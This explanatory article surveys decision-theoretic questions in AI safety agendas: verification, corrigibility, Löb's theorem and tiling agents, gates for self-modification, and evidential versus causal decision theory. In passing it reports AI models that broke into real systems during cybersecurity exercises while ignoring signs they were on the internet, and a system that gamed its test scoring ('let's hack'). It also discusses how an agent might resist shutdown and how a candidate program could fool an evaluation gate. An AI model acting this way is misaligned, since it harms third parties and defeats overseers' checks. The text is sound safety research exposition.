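# Decision-theoretic foundations in research agendas for robust and beneficial AI

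## What verification, validity and control mean, and what the agendas ask

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what each one will lead to. In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is any system that perceives an environment and acts in it. Researchers have long designed such systems with ideas from economics and statistics. They use numbers for how good each outcome is, probabilities for how likely it is, and a rule that combines the two into a choice. Since the end of 2014, several groups have argued that these ideas have gaps, and that filling them would help make very capable AI systems reliable. The gaps concern situations that the classical theory seldom had to cover, such as when a program meets an exact copy of itself, rewrites its own code, or has an off switch that somebody may press.

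The agenda with the widest public support is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook; Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist. It gives examples of research that would help people gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The document was the basis for an open letter with the same title from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Over 8,000 people signed the letter, including the founders of DeepMind, the machine-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The letter's central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

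The signatures are evidence of support for a broad programme, but only weak evidence for support of anything in decision theory. Much of the paper deals with labour markets, law, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and computer security. Questions about the foundations of decision-making take up a few paragraphs in the half on long-term research.

### Verification, validity, security and control

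Russell and colleagues group the ways an AI system can fail, and the research that might prevent each failure, under four headings. *Verification* means showing that a system satisfies its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). *Validity* means ensuring that a system that meets those requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). *Security* means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. *Control* means people's ability to correct, redirect or stop a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

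The vocabulary has mostly lasted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors, and Russell and Tegmark were on its steering committee. Its glossary still contains the questions about building the system right and building the right system, but the term for building the right system is now "validation", and "validity" means how well a test measures what it claims to measure.

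Verification has had its clearest successes in ordinary software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification to get a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify. Ordinary software is correct relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot acts in surroundings its designer only partly knows. Learning adds a further difficulty, because statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's error is at most ε" mostly for simple settings in which the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. Even in those settings, a meaningful guarantee takes a prohibitive number of examples.

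A verification theorem for an agent has this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ (phi) stands for the designer's assumptions about the world and ψ (psi) for the requirements on the agent. For a car, φ might be that its sensors detect every obstacle at least 60 metres ahead and its brakes can always stop it within 50 metres, and ψ might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle. If the software brakes promptly on every detection, ψ follows from φ. This proof is useful where φ holds, but it guarantees nothing on ice, where the car may need more than 50 metres to stop.

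When there is ice, φ is false and the theorem gives no assurance. The safety of the cybersecurity exercises in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also depended on a φ, though nobody had proved a theorem about them. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, and the prompts told the company's Claude models that they had none. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in four incidents the models broke into real organisations' systems while looking for a secret that belonged to a fictional scenario. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faults the models, which tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet.

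Searching for a secret by any available route does little harm inside a sealed simulation, but it can do harm if the simulation isn't sealed. Russell and colleagues single out this kind of case, in which satisfying the requirement ψ is harmful only because the assumption φ about the environment is false.

A verified agent can also do harm when φ is true, if ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues take an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can dump the contents of its dirt container. Suppose the floor holds 10 units of dirt. The robot scores 10 for cleaning the floor once and another 10 each time it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. After n repetitions it has 10(n + 1) points, and the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first cleaning. The robot meets its requirement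 perfectly, but the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

Trained systems now do the same sort of thing, which is called "reward hacking". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

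A designer cannot close this gap by proof, because proving that satisfying ψ leads to good results would require a formal definition of "good results" separate from ψ. No such definition exists, and ψ was itself the attempt to write one. Russell and colleagues add that software engineers commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme with much the same structure. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components: a world model, corresponding to φ; a safety specification, corresponding to ψ; and a verifier, which supplies the assurance. The guarantee may be a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification, rather than an absolute assurance that it never will. The world model should cover every future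 effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many effects rather than too few. Making φ explicit and cautious in this way improves on leaving it unstated, but the guarantee still holds only relative to the model.

Control is what people fall back on when φ turns out to be false, or ψ wrong, with the system already at work.

### Utility, games and equilibrium

For an agent that makes decisions, ψ often contains a rule for choosing, and the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

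EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s, where P(s) is the probability of a state and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if the agent takes action a in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to given ends. It also lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be ranked against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The AI agendas focus instead on where the states, probabilities and actions are supposed to come from when the agent is a computer program.

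A *game* is a situation in which each agent's outcome depends on the other agents' choices as well as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. The table gives their utilities, with the row agent's first.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

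Suppose the row agent thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The expected utility of cooperating is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and that of defecting is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. More generally, if the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The expected utility of defecting is therefore 1 higher for any value of p.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both agents defect, each gets 1, and an agent that switched alone would get 0, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either agent could get 3 instead of 2 by switching alone. Two agents that both follow the standard rule therefore get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Such outcomes are typical of game theory, which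 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as the study of how strategic interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of the players intended.

The calculation implicitly assumes that p stays the same whichever action the agent considers. This is reasonable if the two agents are strangers, but much less obviously so if the other agent is a copy of the first or has already predicted its choice. Much of the dispute over decision theories begins with such cases.

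An equilibrium is also a poor forecast of where learning agents will end up. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no adjustment process that meets a minimal set of conditions always brings players to a Nash equilibrium. They conclude that Nash equilibrium, although it applies to every game, is an incomplete description of long-run behaviour.

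### The open questions in the 2015 paper

Under verification, Russell and colleagues ask how to verify a system that modifies, extends or improves itself, possibly many times in succession. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the natural approach, in which the system proves that new code is as trustworthy as the old before running it. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot use formal methods in the obvious way to gain assurance about a system that works like itself, unless it is inconsistent. Russell and colleagues leave open whether there is a way around this problem, and whether other verification methods of similar strength would also face it. They also want a general theory that links functional specifications to physical states of affairs, because a proof about a program concerns an abstract object rather than the physical machine that runs it.

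Their validity heading holds the densest cluster of decision-theoretic questions:

- How should an agent reason and decide when its computation is limited?
- How should it take account of correlations between its own behaviour and that of its environment or of other agents?
- How should an agent reason if it is embedded in its environment, that is, a physical part of the world it models and acts on?
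- How should it handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not had the computation to work out?

These four questions fall under validity because the formula for expected utility assumes that the agent can compute the sum, that P(s) does not shift with the agent's choice, that the agent stands outside the states it is considering, and that it knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Real machines break these assumptions, so a theorem that includes them in φ can be correct and still not apply to any computer that somebody might build. Russell and colleagues thought the four questions were deeply linked and suggested that researchers take them together. They claimed only that solutions "may" make the behaviour of very capable systems much more reliable and predictable.

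The same heading covers the problem of giving a machine human values. They note that writing an entire body of law into a utility function is far beyond anyone's ability, and that the result would disappoint anyway because legislators write laws expecting people to apply them flexibly. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal, avoids the need to write values out but gives a sophisticated agent a reason to take over the signal. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning as one way forward. In this approach, the system infers a person's preferences from their behavior.

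The security work includes no comparable decision-theoretic question. It covers removing exploitable flaws, detecting intruders and designing "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave in less controlled surroundings. Containers matter most if the harder problems of validity and control remain unsolved.

Research on control covers the subgoals that a goal-directed system will tend to adopt. An agent that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from continuing, including people who want to switch it off or give it a different task. Russell and colleagues called for *corrigible* systems, which are not disposed to resist or manipulate attempts to shut them down, repair them or change their goals. They considered both theoretical and practical work on such systems tractable.

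The other question is when an agent benefits from acquiring resources such as information, safety from disruption and freedom of action, which are useful for almost any task. The proposed research includes studies of goals of limited scope and of the effect of steeply discounting the future. An agent that cares little about next year should have less reason to stockpile resources for it. The proposals also include experiments on simple systems that already show this tendency to acquire resources.

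### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda

Several of these questions come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI released in December 2014 with six supporting papers. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI changed the original title, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", to distinguish the programme from a parallel agenda on machine learning that it planned in 2016.

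Russell and colleagues cite MIRI reports for self-modification, correlated behaviour, embedded agents and logical uncertainty. Where the two agendas agree on these topics, it is partly because one group took up the other's list, so the agreement should not count as two independent findings. For limited computation, Russell and colleagues cite older work by Eric Horvitz from 1987 and by Russell himself from 1995.

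Soares and Fallenstein divide their agenda into three parts and name fourteen technical problems. The largest part, *highly reliable agent design*, asks how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals people give it. They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who in 2002 set a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution, so this too was a φ that did not match the world. The part has four topics:

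- Realistic world-models: what learning problem an agent faces when its own environment computes it, and how to locate the things its goals refer to (diamonds, say) inside whatever model of the world it has learned.
- Decision theory: how to define what would happen if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do, and what that would imply for other programs.
- Logical uncertainty: how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can assign sensible probabilities to logical statements, and which probabilities it should start from.
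- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter one, whose actions it cannot work out in advance, and how it can trust reasoning similar to its own without falling into paradox.

The second part is *error tolerance*. Soares and Fallenstein expect the first versions of any design to contain mistakes, so they ask what sort of reasoning would lead an agent to treat itself as incomplete and possibly flawed. They also ask whether a utility function could let an agent switch preferences on demand without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch, and how to give an agent an incentive to have little impact on the world. Simply instructing a machine not to affect the physical world wouldn't work, because its own memory is physical.

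The remaining part, *value specification*, concerns the goals themselves. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system that sets out to cure cancer and does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. A machine could understand what its makers meant without caring about it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives. Learning values from examples can also go wrong. If the training data label happy people good and suffering people bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour human-shaped puppets that mimic happiness. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want systems that detect ambiguities in their examples and ask the operators about them. They also want better ways to build layered models of the world from sense data, and to extract an operator's preferences from a model of the operator. Finally, they raise the philosophical problem of what one should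 do when uncertain about what one ought to do.

Soares and Fallenstein call ordinary program verification crucial but leave it out of their agenda because an active research community already works on it. They also make a stronger claim than Russell and colleagues, that in this field theoretical understanding has to come before the machines are built.

Later agendas adopted parts of the list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, regrouped MIRI's questions under decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, which means keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a research fund on 30 July 2025, according to its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites work on incentives that would steer strategic AI agents toward desirable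 equilibria. The Singapore document of 2026 makes trustworthy interaction among many agents a priority but has no separate heading for the foundations of decision-making.

Only Russell and colleagues use the 2015 headings, so the last column of the table below applies their definitions to everyone's questions.

| Question | Who asks it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How can an agent trust a successor or a modified version of itself? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein; Demski and Garrabrant | Verification |
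| How should an agent choose when others can predict it, copy it or read its code? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein; UK AISI | Validity |
| How should an agent reason with limited computation? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein; UK AISI | Validity |
| How should an agent reason about a world that contains it? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein; Demski and Garrabrant | Validity |
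| How can a machine learn what people value? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein | Validity |
| What would make an agent accept shutdown and correction? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein | Control |
| How can designers limit an agent's impact or its pursuit of resources? | Russell and colleagues; Soares and Fallenstein | Control |
| Which incentives lead a strategic AI system to outcomes that people want? | UK AISI | Validity and control |

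## Verifying an agent that modifies or replaces itself

A proof about a program covers only the code that engineers checked. If the program later rewrites that code, or builds a better program to take over its work, the proof no longer covers the software that is running. Russell and colleagues therefore treat verifying systems that modify, extend or improve themselves as a separate problem from ordinary verification. Engineers would need an assurance that carries over from each version to the next, including versions they will never see.

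If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the property that matters, the chance that the property survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Soares and Fallenstein note that people often use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. They suggest that an artificial agent might do something similar before making a potentially dangerous change to itself, so they start with agents that act on mathematical proofs.

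### Why a parent cannot compute what its successor will do

If an agent could predict what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this observation the *Vingean principle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. To check a smarter successor for bad behavior, an agent therefore has to reason abstractly from what it knows of the successor's goals and methods. Similarly, a spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict any of its moves.

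Soares and Fallenstein write that existing verification techniques could help ensure that a "smart" drone obeys its rules of engagement. But they say an artificial general that ran a whole war would be much harder to verify, because it would have far more freedom and could come up with strategies nobody expected.

The expected utility formula is little help to an agent deciding whether to build a successor, because the utility of building one depends on everything the successor goes on to do, which the parent cannot work out. Fallenstein and Soares made this criticism in *Vingean Reflection*, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubted that real agents would ever act entirely on proofs, but thought proof-based agents were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

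### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of inference) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T can describe its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode.

Now imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and must keep a condition G true: the plant never releases poisonous gas. The agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that G will hold if it does. If it finds no such proof it does nothing, which is safe. It is considering whether to hand the plant to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory T. The parent can reason as follows:

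1. The successor will take some action b. By the Vingean principle, the parent cannot tell which.
2. The successor's code shows that it acts only on proofs. So, whatever b turns out to be, T proves "b keeps G true".
3. Therefore b keeps G true.

The move from the second line to the third needs the extra premise that if T proves that b keeps G true, then b does keep G true. The parent must prove this premise in T for every b that the successor might choose, because it acts only on proofs in T. The premise looks harmless, since it amounts to assuming that the successor reasons as the parent does and that the parent's reasoning is sound.

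*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why the parent cannot have it. For any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

One might expect a sound theory to endorse "if T proves P, then P" for every P whatever. According to the theorem, it can do so only for the statements that it proves anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". T can then reason like this:

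1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because L is equivalent to that.
2. T also proves that T proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can carry out.
3. Putting the two together, T proves P. So if T proves L, then T proves P.
4. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves L, then P.
5. The last sentence is equivalent to L, so T has just proved L. It follows that T proves "T proves L", and by step 4 it proves P.

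*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* is the special case in which P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, so it says that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, and so is inconsistent.

The successor at the chemical plant can open every valve. To approve the successor in general, the parent must prove in T that if T proves this action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove outright that opening every valve is safe. The same reasoning applies to every other action. The *Löbian obstacle* is that a parent able to give this general approval could also prove any action safe, whether or not it is, so its proofs would be useless as a safety check.

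In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, a paper that Russell and colleagues cite, Weaver (2013) observes that a machine whose goal is for its future theorems to be true cannot affirm even that its present reasoning is sound. The problem therefore arises before the machine changes anything about itself. Weaver also notes that an agent can more easily accept another agent's judgement about one action than give it general permission to act, because general permission requires the first agent to affirm every judgement the second might make.

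### Weaker successors, endless delay and a counter

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor by this method.

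Running out of levels need not matter much in practice, since an agent could start a million levels up. A stranger problem is that every successor, however fast, can prove less than its maker could, when self-improvement was supposed to do the opposite. No agent in the chain would ever approve an exact copy of itself, either.

One might try to avoid the descent with an endless series of theories, each of which proves that whatever the next one proves is true. But this runs into Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*, which Fallenstein and Soares discuss in *Vingean Reflection*. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button at some time, and a new agent takes over every day. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Today's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way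 and leaves the job to tomorrow's agent. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and each agent has proved something false.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agent designs that *tile*, meaning that an agent with the design will approve successors that share it. According to Weaver, they gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

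One of their techniques, parametric polymorphism, works roughly as follows in a simplified form. Add to the theory a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number whose value the theory leaves open, together with this principle:

If κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

The principle is safe, by induction on κ. When κ is 0, it is vacuously true. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number k, then so is everything the theory proves. This is all the principle means when κ is k + 1, so it is true in that case too.

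Every generation can now use the same theory. Suppose each agent at the plant acts only on a proof that no gas will be released for the next κ steps. The parent spends one step building its successor, and this step releases no gas. The successor acts only on a proof that the following κ steps are safe. By the principle, the parent can conclude that the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe. Adding the building step gives 1 + (κ − 1) = κ safe steps, so the parent has the proof it needs. The successor can approve a further successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

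The counter also deals with procrastination. If the goal is for a button to be pressed within κ steps, an agent can't prove that waiting would still meet the goal, because κ might be 0, so it presses the button immediately.

Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for every value of κ and conclude that the plant is safe forever, but no agent in the chain can conclude this, because each can prove safety only for κ steps. The construction is also limited to agents that look for proofs that a condition will hold, whereas most real decisions involve weighing probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only a crude extension to expected utility and left the general case open.

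### From proof to probability

Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the difficulties facing agents that rely on formal proof carry over to early attempts at combining logic with probability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Löb's theorem follows from a few assumptions about what "T proves" means. If "T proves" is replaced with "the agent knows", the assumptions are that the agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows when it knows something, and knows every theorem. Standard logics make all three assumptions and add that whatever the agent knows is true. These logics become inconsistent once the language allows sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle and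 presents them as a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief.

The few people who still work on tiling have mostly moved away from proofs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was continuing it, and thought the results were far from offering useful, non-obvious advice about real systems. In the comments on the post, Demski reported losing interest in the Löbian approach. Results about probabilities seemed strong enough to Demski, and their solutions looked less suspicious. Demski also thought it seemed better to aim to prove some properties of a whole system than to prove a safety condition for every action.

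A version of the Vingean problem also arises in the probabilistic work. An early tool was the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets a program predict the output of any computation, including its own. Agents with such oracles can form beliefs about themselves without paradox, but they can also predict everything a successor will do. Demski does not count this as a solution, because it is easy to trust an agent when one can predict its every action.

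A later theorem by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport has a related weakness. It gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself, but one condition is that the agent already knows which choices its future calculations will favour. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this condition. If the agent's knowledge of its future choices is off by ε, the advantage it might see in modifying itself grows by at most ε. For the agent to become stable, however, the error must shrink towards zero uniformly across all available self-modifications as the agent learns, and the theorem does not guarantee this.

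Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports that four people worked on the project under Demski's supervision in spring 2025 and that someone had shown interest in experiments. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski now asks research trainees when one idealised reasoner should trust another, given that both have limited computing power. The first represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents the progress of AI.

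*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the goal of exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. It argues that the logical obstacles limit how far a system can improve itself but do not rule out self-improvement.

Some researchers doubt that this problem needs separate study. The Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* argues that a reasoner as good as a person would treat modifying or replacing itself as one more decision under logical uncertainty. If so, researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and if they don't, they could safely leave it to such an AI. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. But they think it would be prudent to check this kind of reasoning in particular, because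 people make mistakes, and they consider it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is.

The essay's argument is the better one for choosing what to research first, but it is a weaker reason for confidence, because a human-level system might misjudge its successors just as people misjudge theirs.

### A checker outside the agent

The Löbian obstacle arises when one agent gives another general permission to act. If a separate program checks each successor or plan, the parent never has to prove that its own theory is sound. Weaver mentions a related option, restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, and here the protected part would be the checker.

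*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, is built on this separation. Its verifier has to produce an auditable proof that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model. The AI that proposes a plan can be arbitrarily clever and opaque, because its proposal is not accepted until the proof passes. Developers require a new proof from the same verifier for each new version. Löb's theorem still applies to the verifier, which cannot establish its own soundness. People therefore have to examine the verifier, a small program that does not change, and judge for themselves whether to trust it.

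*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working example. The system is a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change the rules of the level below. A person, a language model or a search procedure may propose a change, but must attach a Lean proof that the new rules extend the old ones without disturbing them. Lean is a programming language with a small trusted core that checks proofs. One accepted change makes a number act as multiplication when it appears in the function position, so (2 3 4) now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that it preserves the old results.

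The test is strict enough to be safe, but it is too strict for many purposes. If the original rules contained an error, correcting it would change an old result, so the checker would reject the correction too. The standard of acceptance can itself be changed, subject to a check one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

Russell and colleagues had left open whether verification methods other than formal proof would run into similar problems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the answer. It considers any automatic gate, such as a test suite or an AI reviewer, that always reaches a decision on whether to replace a program with a new version. In the general case, no such gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current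 program is bad. Someone submits a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting the candidate lets in a program that is no better, while rejecting it turns away an improvement.

Randomising the gate that decides which candidate modifications to accept doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to err a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code from whoever writes the candidates makes it harder to find a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it must fail to accept infinitely many true ones. Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure.

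Setting limits in advance on running time and on the number of candidates restores the guarantee. The self-referring candidate's trick then fails because a program that runs the whole gate inside itself cannot finish before the gate's time limit. But the guarantee now applies to the score within the time limit, which can diverge from the real objective even without such a trick. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, and so score 0. If each update makes one task fast and breaks another, then after five updates every update has passed and the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has dropped from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose this loss.

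### Where the guarantees are weakest

If an agent is checked from outside, it doesn't need to trust itself, but the check then depends mostly on the world model and the specification. Kumar (2017), a researcher in formal methods, thought that proofs for AI were premature because nobody yet knew clearly what to specify. At the time, Kumar expected formal methods to improve understanding in only one area, reasoning about more powerful agents. A specification for a lift controller can state that the doors stay shut while the lift moves, but it is much harder to define mathematically what counts as harming or misleading a person.

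Gaps in the world model can make a plan far riskier than even a very strong guarantee implies. Suppose a verifier establishes that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of violating the specification, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters. The overall risk could then be slightly above 1%, and a stronger proof would barely reduce it. Capable search processes also tend to find the omissions, as the evolved circuit did when it used its own wiring as a radio.

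Defenders of the approach can reply that it need not cover everything at once. This is convincing for systems that do one job in a well-understood setting. Engineers already have good models of power grids, chemical reactors and aircraft, and where knowledge runs out, a cautious model can err on the side of overstating the dangers. But a general assistant that writes emails, buys goods and runs other software acts mostly through people, and no comparable model of people exists, so a verifier strict enough to be safe might approve very little.

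### Cheap proofs and the physical world

For decades, the practical objection to all such schemes was that proofs took too much work. Verifying seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. Amin argues that the situation has changed because tools in which a small trusted checker validates evidence from an untrusted source are becoming practical at scale, and language models can now propose a modification together with a proof that it preserves the properties the system needs.

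This division of labour suits the designs of Amin and of Dalrymple and colleagues particularly well, because a small checker verifies each proof and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Requiring a proof for every update would be impractical at the pace of the seL4 work, but it becomes practical if language models can write most of the proofs. Amin's example is small, though, and gives little idea of how much work a proof about a large program would take.

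Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the logical limits. An agent still cannot prove in T that whatever T proves is true, and an automatic gate still cannot recognise every improvement. A valid proof also does not show that the theorem was worth proving, so somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it captures what people want. That work grows with the number of proofs.

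Russell and colleagues' other request under verification was for a general theory linking specifications to physical states of affairs, and that theory is hardly any closer. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error assumes that the chip carries out each instruction as its documentation describes. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because manufacturers design and test chips to match the documentation, but nobody designs hospitals, rivers or crowds to match a description. Russell and colleagues hoped that such a theory would let people predict and control systems that only approximate rational agents, and perhaps prove that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. For an agent working in a hospital, that would mean proving something about patients and equipment as well as code.

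## Choosing well when others can predict or copy the agent

Proving that a program follows its decision rule does little good if the rule picks bad actions. The standard rule compares what would happen under each available action, but Soares and Fallenstein objected that nobody had satisfactorily defined "would happen". A deterministic program in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action. To compare that action with the others, the program has to describe worlds in which its code does something it does not actually do. Soares and Fallenstein called the missing account a *theory of counterfactuals*. It would yield a procedure that always identifies the best action available to a given agent, in a given environment, for a given set of preferences.

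Engineers can usually ignore the problem. A route planner can compare the motorway with the back road by simulating the drive along each, because the traffic doesn't depend on how one car's planner reasons. But if half the cars in the city run the same planner on the same data, whichever road it picks will fill up, even though no single car causes the jam. The definition of "would happen" matters in cases like this, where something else in the world depends on the agent's reasoning other than through the agent's own action.

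### Weighing evidence and weighing causes

Philosophers have two well-developed answers. In *evidential decision theory*, the agent weights each state of the world by how likely the state is given that the agent takes the action:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

In *causal decision theory*, it asks only what the action would bring about or leave in place:

V(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) × U(a, s)

The box and arrow stand for "if the agent did a, then s would be the case". Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, discusses a strict definition by Jordan Howard Sobel, under which the conditional is true when either s is already the case and would remain so if the agent did a, or s is not the case but a would cause it.

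The formulas come apart in the prisoner's dilemma when the other player is a near-copy of the agent. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector against 0 for a lone cooperator. Let q be the probability that the two players act alike, whichever action the agent takes. The evidential values are:

- Cooperate: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q
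- Defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Cooperating has the higher value when 4q is greater than 3, so an evidential agent cooperates if q exceeds 0.75. Against a copy that makes the same choice as the agent 98% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.96 and defecting 1.04.

A causal agent reasons that the copy is in another room and that nothing it does now can affect the copy's choice. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating, just as it is against a stranger, so the agent defects even when it knows the other player runs the same code.

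Soares and Fallenstein consider this a mistake. The copies have no causal connection, but they must logically behave identically, so an agent that varies its own action while holding its copy's action fixed is considering an impossible outcome. Defenders of causal decision theory accept that the copies will act alike but deny that this gives the agent any influence over its copy.

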